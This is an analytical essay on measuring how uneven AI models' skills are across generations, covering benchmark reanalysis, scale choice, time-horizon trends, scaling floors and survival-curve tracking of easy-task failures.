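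Because these scores have human norms, they can be used directly in the jaggedness index. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues don't calculate the index, but their three composite scores, with C = 3, give 2.7 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Gemini, they give 2.3 for 1.5 Flash and 2.8 for the stronger 1.5 Pro. The index is higher for 1.5 Pro because it did much better on the verbal tests, while both models scored 50 on perceptual reasoning. At scores that low, the Wechsler test can't show whether perceptual reasoning also improved.

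The researchers therefore built a harder battery, the AIQ Benchmark, with nine subtests and 428 items. In the vocabulary subtest, the model must define mostly rare words. Four working-memory subtests use sequences of 2 to 1,600 elements. In three of them, the model must pick out a sequence of numbers unchanged, reversed or sorted, and in the fourth, a sorted mixture of letters and numbers. Pattern completion uses abstract figures, and anomaly detection uses pictures missing an essential part. The remaining two subtests are the matched algebra tests about balanced scales, one in words and one in pictures.

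The table shows the percentage of items that each Gemini model answered correctly.

| Subtest | Items | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Numbers, unchanged | 18 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
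| Numbers, reversed | 18 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Numbers, sorted | 18 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Letters and numbers, sorted | 18 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion | 45 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Anomaly detection | 49 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

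Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that development is highly uneven, with language far ahead of vision, and that visual-perceptual organisation "remained largely stagnant". The first three models' anomaly-detection scores fit that description, staying between 53% and 55%, but 3.1 Pro scored 80%.

Their leading example has weakened too. The gap between algebra in words and algebra in pictures was 6 items out of 39 for 1.5 Flash, 13 for 1.5 Pro and 8 for 2.5 Pro. It was only 1 for 3.0 Flash, and 3.1 Pro answered 38 of the 39 correctly in both formats. If the architecture could not handle the visual version, the gap should not have closed. A deeper visual limit is still possible, since both tests are now too easy to reveal a small difference, but the algebra tests no longer provide evidence for one.

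The paper's statistical analysis doesn't show whether progress was uneven either, because it estimates one overall improvement for each model across all nine subtests. Testing for uneven progress would require a separate estimate of each model's improvement on each subtest. The analysis estimates the log-odds of a correct answer for each model, allowing some subtests and items to be harder than others. The estimated odds of a correct answer were about 52 times as high for 3.1 Pro as for 1.5 Flash, with a 95% interval from 27 to 101.

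Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and reported a similar pattern of uneven development in visual reasoning. The visual results cover only four of the six, because o1-mini and o3-mini don't accept images.

### The same scores on two scales

None of this gives a spread over generations. The next table does, but its figures are a recalculation from the published accuracies and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues are not responsible for them. Because the AIQ Benchmark has no human norms, they are spreads of raw scores and not a jaggedness index. (Nobody finds it easy to reverse 1,600 digits.)

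Accuracy spread is in percentage points, and log-odds spread uses the natural logarithm. Half a success and half a failure are added to every subtest because a perfect score would otherwise have infinite log-odds.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy spread | Log-odds spread | Accuracy spread without Vocabulary | Log-odds spread without Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 52.4% | 19.4 | 1.10 | 12.7 | 0.51 |
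| 1.5 Pro | 61.7% | 20.0 | 1.15 | 16.6 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 16.6 | 1.22 | 15.6 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 15.3 | 1.33 | 15.6 | 1.31 |
| 3.0 Flash | 93.3% | 9.8 | 1.03 | 10.2 | 1.01 |
| 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 8.1 | 1.06 | 8.4 | 0.94 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy spread falls by more than half, while log-odds spread hardly changes. Without Vocabulary, accuracy spread still falls, but log-odds spread nearly doubles. The same answers from the same models could therefore support the conclusion that Gemini is becoming more even, staying as uneven as before, or becoming less even. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models, so going from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro mixes a change of size with a change of generation, but comparing only the Pro models leads to the same three conclusions.

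The two scales give different results because accuracy has a ceiling. If two skills improve while staying 2 units apart in log-odds, the gap between their accuracies still changes. When the weaker skill is at −3 and the stronger at −1, their accuracies are 5% and 27%, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap is 46 points when they are at −1 and 1, and 4 points when they are at 3 and 5. The accuracy gap therefore widens as the skills approach the middle of the scale and narrows as they approach the top.

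If a set of scores averages m per cent, its standard deviation can't exceed √(m(100 − m)). This limit is 49.9 points for 1.5 Flash and 22.0 points for 3.1 Pro, and their actual spreads are 39% and 37% of those limits. Most of the apparent evening-out is therefore what any battery of tests would show as its average rises from 52% to 95%.

Vocabulary affects the spread so much because the models had nearly perfect scores on it from the start. It accounts for more than half of the variance in 1.5 Flash's accuracy scores. As scores on the other subtests rose closer to it, the spread fell. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues noticed that the models did about as well on rare words as on common ones, so the subtest wasn't measuring much. It would be reasonable to drop it, but the tester has to decide that before calculating the spread.

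Noise weakens the result further. Four subtests have only 18 items each, and a model with a true success rate of 50% on such a test will typically score about 12 points too high or too low. After subtracting noise as in *GENSTRAT*, the accuracy spread across all nine subtests still falls substantially, from 17.2 points for 1.5 Flash to 7.5 for 3.1 Pro. Without Vocabulary, the fall almost disappears: the spread goes from 8.3 to 7.8, compared with 12.7 to 8.4 before the subtraction. Chance alone would be expected to produce more than half of 1.5 Flash's variance across those eight subtests.

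The log-odds figures are no more reliable, because 3.1 Pro got 18 out of 18 on all four working-memory subtests. A perfect score shows that the success rate is high, but not how high. A model that is right 98% of the time will get 18 out of 18 about seven times in ten, and one that is right 85% of the time will do so about once in twenty. The bootstrap interval does not reflect this uncertainty, because redrawing 18 correct answers always produces 18 correct answers. The published interval for these scores therefore runs from 100% to 100%.

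The reported stability of the log-odds spread depends on the half-success correction, and half is only a convention. If the tester instead adds a whole success and a whole failure, the spread falls from 1.08 for 1.5 Flash to 0.92 for 3.1 Pro. If the tester adds a tenth of each, it rises from 1.12 to 1.54. This stability is still a good reason to distrust the fall in accuracy spread, but it is weak evidence that Gemini's unevenness has lasted.

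Only harder or longer tests can fix this. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues say their benchmark is unlikely to be sensitive enough for future models and recommend generating new items of adjustable difficulty. A tester should aim for each subtest to produce at least a few failures from the best model and a few successes from the worst. Where that is impossible, it is better to report that the subtest has reached its ceiling than to give a precise score. Multiple-choice questions also create a floor. Pattern completion has five options, so guessing gives 20%, and 1.5 Flash's 28.9% is not clearly better than that.

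### Batteries that give the opposite answer

On a different cognitive battery, the spread in accuracy rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored both models on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence built on a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and full marks mean the proficiency of a well-educated adult.

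GPT-4 scored 8 for general knowledge, 6 for reading and writing, 4 for maths, 4 for retrieving memories, 3 for speed and 2 for working memory. It scored zero for reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 had perfect scores in reading and writing and in maths, along with 9 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It still scored zero for long-term memory storage. If we convert each score to a percentage, the spread is 26.9 points for GPT-4 and 31.3 for GPT-5.

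The rise in spread from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is weak evidence for the lasting view. A bounded scale leaves the most room for spread in the middle, and OpenAI's average on the battery rose from 27% with GPT-4 to 57% with GPT-5, moving from the lower part of the scale to the middle. Gemini's average on the AIQ Benchmark moved from the middle towards the top. Spread would therefore tend to rise in the first case and fall in the second even if relative unevenness had not changed in either family. GPT-4's four scores of zero also hide any differences among its weakest abilities. The zero for memory storage is more informative because it did not change while the average doubled, but it is one ability in two models, the later of them from 2025.

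Removing the ceiling on scores creates another difficulty, because spread can then grow with ability. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models for as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could produce in answer to each of 155 scientific questions. A model's score on a question was the number of ideas it gave before it began to repeat itself or stopped making sense, so there was no maximum. The strongest models produced many ideas on some questions and very few on others, while the weakest produced few on all of them.

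A model that doubled its output on every question would also double its standard deviation, so counts need a relative measure of spread, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Mathur and colleagues compared different models from eight providers, not one family over time, and used another language model to judge coherence.

### Whether the profile keeps its shape

Spread can stay the same while the strong and weak skills change places. To distinguish fixed gaps from this turnover, a tester should also correlate each generation's skill scores with those of the next. A correlation near 1 means the same skills remain strong and the same ones weak, while a correlation near 0 means a skill's old score does little to predict its new one.

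Reynolds uses this correlation to check whether a single model keeps its profile when the testing conditions change, for example after a delay or without its usual tools. The method also works across generations, and his main warning about it still applies. The correlation is exactly 1 even if every score is cut in half or every skill moves twice as far from the average. Any report of the correlation should therefore include the average and the spread.

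For the six Gemini models, the correlation between the accuracies of successive models, again recalculated, ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, but between the first and last models it is only 0.35. The profile therefore changed gradually but substantially. Anomaly detection was the fourth-highest of 1.5 Flash's nine scores and the lowest of 3.1 Pro's. Reversing numbers went from the third-lowest score to a perfect one. Pattern completion was 1.5 Flash's lowest score and is 3.1 Pro's second-lowest, about level with anomaly detection.

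That looks like some turnover with one persistent weakness, but nine subtests are too few to be confident. The usual method for calculating a confidence interval for a correlation transforms it to a scale on which its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of skills. With nine skills, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is consistent with both a complete reshuffle and a profile that mostly kept its shape. With a hundred skills, the interval would extend roughly 0.2 on either side.

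Ceilings distort the correlation as well. Four of 3.1 Pro's scores are tied at 100%, so their true order is unknown. On the log-odds scale, the correlation between the first and last models is 0.62, but without Vocabulary it drops back to 0.35. If the vanishing version is right, the correlation will eventually become useless, because the real differences between skills will be smaller than the noise and the order of the scores will be mostly luck.

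### Choosing the scale

Accuracy is the right scale when every failure does about the same harm. Suppose a company sends a model 1,000 requests of each of two kinds, and the model fails on 200 of one kind and 10 of the other. If the next generation cuts those failures to 20 and 1, the company has fewer failures to deal with and the gap between the two kinds falls from 190 to 19, whatever happens to the log-odds. But as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* emphasises, a good average doesn't make a model easy to use if its users can't tell where it is reliable. The company therefore still needs the individual scores.

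Log-odds are a suitable scale for testing whether general progress reaches all skills equally. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, and so does going from 98% to 99%. The first is a gain of 5 points and the second of 1, but in log-odds they are almost the same, 0.75 and 0.70. The vanishing version predicts that weak skills will catch up. A claim that they are doing so should also hold in log-odds, on tests with enough questions to measure the highest scores accurately.

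Neither scale can show whether a model has overtaken people. To find out, the tester needs to measure how far each score is from a human bar, especially the score for the lowest skill. Human standard deviations work as units when people's scores vary a lot, as they do on a maths competition. On an easy task, people's scores vary so little that a plain difference in accuracy works better. With a bar of 90%, the model that scored 4% on the easy task above falls 86 points short and its successor falls 10 points short, whereas the clipped index shows no progress.

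## Comparing how fast weak and strong skills improve

The spread between skills can shrink for reasons other than weak skills catching up, so a tester should also measure how fast each skill improves. To do this, the tester plots successive models' scores on each skill against a measure of progress, such as release date, and fits a straight line whose slope is the improvement rate. The scores should be in log-odds or on another scale that doesn't stop at 100%.

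The cleanest way to measure the difference between the two skills' slopes is to subtract the strong skill's score from the weak skill's score for each model and fit a single line to the results. If the line rises, the weak skill is catching up. Subtracting also removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as an unusually small model size.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

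Measuring progress against release date shows how long a gap might last, but not what causes the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and more computing power for the rest. If spending on computing slowed, skills would probably improve more slowly, especially those that depend most on computing power.

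Training compute has the opposite weakness as an axis, because it leaves out improvements in data and methods. Developers also often keep the figures secret, so many studies use model size instead. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge answers from 41 language models to more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. Newer models beat older ones by about the same margin on short and long tasks, but larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks. Whether long tasks appear to fall behind therefore depends on whether the axis is release date or model size.

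Measuring a skill against a general capability index comes closest to testing the question in dispute, which is whether the skill improves when models improve overall. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks but lacks an interpretable unit. This comparison doesn't show how long improvement takes, so a skill can keep pace with the index and still take ten years to become useful. The comparison can also be circular. If the index is a plain average of the skills under test, their slopes against it must average exactly 1, so one skill can rise faster than the index only if another rises more slowly.

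### Curves that start late or level off

Accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve. Converting accuracy to log-odds can straighten a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, but not one that levels off at 70%.

Suppose two skills follow identical S-curves, one two years behind the other. At first the later skill barely seems to improve. Then it rises quickly while the earlier one levels off, so it seems to be catching up fast, even though both improve at the same rate at any given score. Plotting the log-odds of success would show two parallel lines, but only if the test could distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and few tests can. A tester should therefore compare the slopes over the same range of scores, say from 20% to 80%, as well as over the same years.

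Early data are also of little use for predicting where a curve will level off. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the early points can therefore produce very different estimates of the final level.

Every slope needs an error bar. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) computes one with the bootstrap, resampling the set of models 10,000 times. This error bar reflects uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks, so a tester should resample the tasks too.

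### A scale measured in human working time

The *time horizon* of a model is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

log-odds of success = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here h is the horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success (log-odds of zero), and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles. The horizon isn't how long the model works, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. Individual tasks of that length can have a higher or lower chance of success than 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had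 mixed results on the rest.

This scale doesn't stop at 100%, so in principle it can track both a strong skill and a weak one over many generations of models. In practice, it is limited by the length of the longest tasks in the test. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Suppose a model's strong skill has a horizon of 100 minutes and its weak skill has one of 2 minutes. The strong skill's horizon is 50 times as long, a gap of 5.6 doublings. If both horizons double every 4 months, the ratio stays at 50 and the weak skill stays about 23 months behind. If the weak skill's horizon doubles every 3 months instead, the gap shrinks by a twelfth of a doubling each month (1/3 − 1/4), and the weak skill catches up in about 68 months. The table also includes a weak skill that improves more slowly, and uses an eight-hour working day as a fixed human benchmark.

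| Weak skill doubles every | Ratio after one year | Later | Weak skill reaches 8 hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 | Gap closes after 5.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 months | 50 | Ratio stays at 50 | 2.6 years |
| 7 months | 122 | Gap keeps widening | 4.6 years |

The weak skill passes the bar in all three cases, if the trends last that long. In the slowest case, the strong skill's horizon is about 3,000 times as long by then.

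### METR's comparison across domains

The example resembles what METR found for computer use in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long people need for each task. It estimated both h and β where it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and solved for h. It used only frontier models, meaning those with a longer horizon than every earlier model.

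| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest maths, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubles every 2–6 months |
| Computer use, through images or page code | 40–100 times shorter | About as fast, roughly 2 years behind |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

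METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use looks like the middle row of the worked example, with a large gap and similar slopes. Driving looks like a more extreme version of the last row. If software doubles every 4 months and driving every 20, the ratio between them grows about fivefold each year.

The driving figure is the least comparable. METR took the average distance Teslas travelled before their drivers had to take over, from a website that collects users' reports, and converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. METR adds that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slope may reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving in general.

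For OSWorld, which tests computer use through screen images, METR had only overall scores and so had to assume β. The same assumption made progress look faster than it was on a coding benchmark where METR could check. Models may also fail OSWorld for shallow reasons. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures, though clicking might not explain the similar lag on WebArena, which gives the model the code of the page. According to Epoch AI, people score only about 73% on OSWorld themselves, with a median time of 112 seconds, compared with a little over 40% for the best systems when it made the comparison.

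METR's most important caveat for this dispute is that OSWorld was nearly its only domain with short horizons. METR doesn't know whether such domains will catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that benchmarks tend to cover areas likely to progress soon after publication, because most benchmarks are cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to train on.

### When a doubling isn't a fixed amount of progress

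Comparing doubling times assumes that each doubling reflects about the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's software data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and how that difficulty rose with human working time, without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

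A weak skill could seem to be catching up with a strong one just because it is crossing a range where tasks take people longer without getting much harder, and the strong skill has already passed that range. Computer use, with a horizon of a minute or two in 2025, would have been about to enter such a range if its tasks were like METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time for any new set of tasks. If the curve is flat or kinked, multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same gain in ability.

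Sometimes the curve is almost flat everywhere. On METR's video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about clips under two minutes and 67.4% about clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which mainly shows that a video's length has little to do with how hard the questions about it are.

Mertens and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale. Their horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's software trend. Yet the models' failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The two figures are consistent because the doubling time equals the loss in log-odds per doubling of task length, divided by the gain in log-odds per month:

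- A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which is 0.081 per doubling.
- Success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70% in 15 months, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or 0.029 a month.
- 0.081 / 0.029 ≈ 2.8 months.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the curve for METR's tasks is four times as steep. With that curve, the same monthly gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled faster (every 1.6 months), but the failure rate took longer to halve (at least 3.2 years).

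They prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, which is clearly right for tasks like theirs. METR excludes a benchmark if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models, so it would probably exclude this one. Testers should apply a similar rule to both skills before comparing their doubling times.

### What slopes by skill showed in 2026

The best-documented new series covers hacking, a strong skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates horizons for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that these horizons doubled roughly every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even that trend, and AISI says it can't yet tell whether they belong to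 a new, faster one.

Part of that change may come from the dates covered, since the 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024 and the older series goes back to 2023. The software trend in METR (2026) also depends on the dates covered. Its doubling time is 196 days when measured since 2019 and 131 days when measured since 2023, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 for the latter. If a tester measured one skill over the longer period and another over the shorter one, the two would appear to improve at different rates even if they didn't.

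AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. AISI's own pre-Mythos estimate for hacking falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so software and hacking could easily be improving at the same rate. Further comparison will need a harder test, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process.

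For weak skills, most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions about pictures, and most of it has model size on the horizontal axis. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 such models from two families and described their error rate L as

L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β.

N is the size of the model's language component, and R is the number of pieces the model divides the picture into. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β (a different β from METR's) set how fast each kind of error shrinks, and e∞ is the floor, the error that remains however large N and R become. Most of the fitted floors for reading text in pictures were close to zero, but the floor for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite photographs was 78%. The skill a task required explained 37% of the variation between floors, while the kind of picture explained only 8%.

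If the floors are real, scaling up these models will never bring the weak skills level with the strong ones. But the floors are extrapolated from models whose language components have at most 72 billion parameters, and a wrong answer key would also produce a permanent floor. Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through each series of models, and found that 31% of these question-series pairs had an average accuracy below 20% across all model sizes. In this group, the probability the models assigned to the right answer barely rose with scale. The selection makes this less surprising, because a question that small models missed and larger ones mostly got right would have had too high an average to be included.

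Other studies also find flat slopes. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 models on conservation, the understanding that a quantity can stay the same while its appearance changes. Model size explained 2% of the variation in scores. In *KidVis* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, the Qwen3-VL models peaked at 8 billion parameters and did worse at 30 billion. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that size had a clear effect on only some of its 13 tasks, and that the effect could depend on the model family. On judging volume, for example, Qwen3.5 gained 6 percentage points and Gemma4 gained 27. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports subtasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, although with so many subtasks and pairs of models, some reversals would occur by chance.

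*More Than Seeing* (2026), by contrast, found that spatial reasoning improved with both model size and data when models were trained on text and pictures together from the start. A skill that doesn't improve with model size may also still improve in later releases. Large and small models from the same series usually share much of their training data and methods, which a developer can change in the next generation. Gemini's near-perfect score on the picture version of the algebra test came after several generations, not from a larger model in the same series.

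### Do skills with checkable answers improve faster?

Toner's first reason for expecting jaggedness to last is that some tasks are easier to verify than others. This would also explain why some skills improve faster. According to The Decoder, Karpathy makes the same argument and contrasts mathematics and code with writing and consulting.

This can be tested. Before looking at any scores, independent raters should grade each skill by how cheaply and reliably a program can mark an attempt. The explanation predicts that skills with higher grades have steeper slopes, and that the difference grew once developers began training heavily on checkable tasks. It also predicts that a good automatic marker for an unmarkable skill would make that skill speed up. (The Decoder mentions rumours that OpenAI had a universal verifier of this kind, but says nothing concrete has come of them.)

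The timing fits fairly well, since METR's software trend sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. A rough calculation also supports the explanation. AISI reports that success on software tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025, a gain of roughly 1.6 in log-odds a year. Success on the open-ended work tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied rose by about 0.35 a year. But the two tests cover different periods and difficulties, and disagreement among human judges would lower the measured rate for the open-ended tasks.

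The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken experts mainly on bounded, well-specified tasks that are easy to evaluate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to show that AI has overtaken experts on tasks where answers can't be marked reliably.

The best evidence against the checkability explanation comes from the study by Mertens and colleagues. Newer models improved by similar amounts across nearly all job families, from management to social services. If checkability strongly determined how fast skills improve, computing and mathematical jobs should have improved much faster than the others. However, the data stop in the third quarter of 2025, and the tasks had to fit in a prompt and an answer of 700 words. A computing task in that format gives a model little chance to write a program, run it and correct it, which is where training on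 checkable results should help most.

Vision is harder to explain, because many models improve slowly on visual questions even when they are easy to mark, as ActiveVision's are. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to missing data in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. People who caption a photograph rarely state what any viewer can see. They might write "at the game today!" and leave out how many people are standing behind the field. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, only about 0.1% of captions actually describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". More captions of the same kind don't fix this, but Kamath and colleagues found that captions written to include the missing information improved the models' reasoning.

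A skill with checkable answers therefore won't necessarily improve quickly. Developers still have to train on it, and the model has to succeed often enough to learn from rewards. To isolate the effect of checkability, a tester could score the same work both with a program and by judging it as a whole. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when a program marks it, but that finding only compares scores at one time. If checkability speeds up improvement, the program-marked score should also rise faster over several generations of models on the same tasks.

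### Which slopes favour which view

If weak skills improve faster than strong ones, that favours vanishing, but only if the pattern holds on more than one scale and for skills chosen in advance. If they improve at the same rate or more slowly, that favours overtaking. If they don't improve at all, that favours fixed gaps, but only if the general index has risen over the same period. A weak skill that stays flat for a long time and then jumps fits turnover if other skills have gone flat in the meantime, and vanishing if none have.

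Data from a few model generations can rarely distinguish these patterns. Suppose the weak skill's horizon doubles every 3 months and the strong skill's every 4, a difference of one doubling a year, and the ratio between them typically strays from its trend by a factor of two. Six models spread evenly over two years would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.7 to 2.7 doublings a year, which would not rule out a widening gap. Twelve models over four years would narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 1.5, but by then developers may have changed their methods enough to alter both trends.

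Two errors make weak skills look more likely to catch up with strong ones than they are. The first is to keep measuring a strong skill after models have reached the limit of the test. Its measured improvement then slows, so the weak skill seems to gain on it. Models have already reached that limit on AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks. The second is to use the same scores both to identify a model's weak skills and to start the trend line. Some of those scores were low by chance and would have risen anyway, so the trend line should start with the next model.

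Computer use is still the most useful case to follow, because METR found it far behind stronger skills but improving at a similar rate. Success rates on individual computer-use tasks would let testers estimate β instead of assuming it. Collecting them is at the top of METR's list of possible future experiments.

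## Following newly found easy-task failures until they close

A test battery can only track the skills its makers thought of. Testers can also collect easy tasks that current models get wrong, then retest every later release on them to see which failures close and how soon. Failures found in the same period by the same rule form a *failure cohort*. The method comes from medicine, where researchers follow a group of patients from diagnosis onwards.

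### Setting up a cohort

The tester writes the entry rule before the search starts, listing the models, their settings, the hours of searching and what counts as a failure. The tester also has to decide awkward cases, such as whether to include failures caused by a missing tool, because that choice changes the cohort. R&D World describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice mode had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix might take another year.

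Each candidate task then needs testing on far more than three or five people. If at least 45 out of 50 people must solve a task for it to qualify, one that only 72% of adults can solve would almost never qualify, while one that 96% can solve nearly always would.

Models give different answers on different attempts, so the tester also needs repeated runs. An entry rule might require a model to fail at least half of 20 fresh attempts. If closure means a failure rate below 10%, the tester needs more runs to show it. Ten correct answers out of ten aren't enough, because a model that fails 26% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 20 tries. A better rule allows at most 4 failures in 100 attempts. A model that fails 10% of the time would pass only about 2% of the time, and one that fails 2% of the time would pass about 95% of the time.

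The same threshold applies to variants of the task that the developer hasn't seen. The tester should write these at the start, keep them sealed, and use a fresh batch at each release, since a developer may be able to read whatever testers send to its models. Some variants should reverse the right answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show why with a question that fooled most chatbots in February 2026: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away in order to wash the car. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. But a model that has learned to say "drive" whenever it sees such a question also gets it right. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the right answer is to walk, and that model fails. (Passing unseen variants still doesn't prove that the developer didn't patch the weakness.)

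Retests have to keep the settings fixed, because settings alone can change a score a great deal. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave several models identical charts and asked which way each symbol pointed. Grok was right 64.1% of the time in its fast mode and 96.6% in its thinking mode. Claude, accessed through its API, scored 98.6% with the full instructions and 50.1% with a shortened version. The tester should also rerun the original model as a baseline, because some failures will seem to close by chance.

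### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of a cohort still open after each release. Suppose a cohort starts with 40 failures.

| Release | Open beforehand | Closed at this release | Share closing | Share of cohort still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 30 | 12 | 40% | 45% |
| Third | 18 | 6 | 33% | 30% |

The median closure time is two releases, when the curve drops below 50%. With only 40 failures, the 30% still open at the end has a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%, even if the failures are independent. The tester can't calculate a mean closure time, because nobody knows whether or when the last 12 failures will close.

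Statisticians call those 12 failures *censored* because they stayed open through the third release and their later history is unknown. Counting them as permanent would favour the lasting view, while dropping them would favour the transient view because only failures that closed would remain.

When a developer replaces a model with a successor, the tester follows the successor. When a whole model family disappears, the tester treats its open failures as censored at the last release tested. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to handle censoring. It multiplies together the shares of failures that stayed open at each release, counting only those still under observation.

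For example, suppose a developer shuts down one family after the first release, with 5 of the 30 remaining failures still open. That leaves 25 to retest. If 10 of them close at the second release and 5 of the other 15 at the third, the estimated share still open is

0.75 × (15/25) × (10/15) = 30%.

Treating the five lost failures as open would give 37.5%, and treating them as closed would give 25%. The 30% estimate assumes the lost failures would have closed at the same rate as the others. That assumption is doubtful if the developer dropped the family because it was weak, so a careful tester also reports the range.

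Closed failures can also come back. If three of the 28 closed failures return at the third release, 15 of the 40 are open, or 37.5%, but a curve that counts only first closures still shows 30%. The tester should keep testing failures after they close and publish both figures.

### Comparing one cohort with the next

Old failures would also close if new ones kept replacing them, so it is useful to compare cohorts of failures found at different times. The comparison should cover whether later cohorts close faster and whether the same search effort finds fewer failures.

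Suppose 200 hours of searching each year produce 40 failures in 2026, 22 in 2027 and 9 in 2028, and the share closed by the second release rises from 55% to 70% to 85%. That would be strong evidence for the transient view. If the searches instead produce 40, 38 and 41 failures and the share stays near 55%, the lasting view has held up over that period, even if every failure from 2026 has closed by the end of it. If the number of failures stays constant but they close faster each year, that would mean developers have become quicker at repairs while new failures remain as easy to find.

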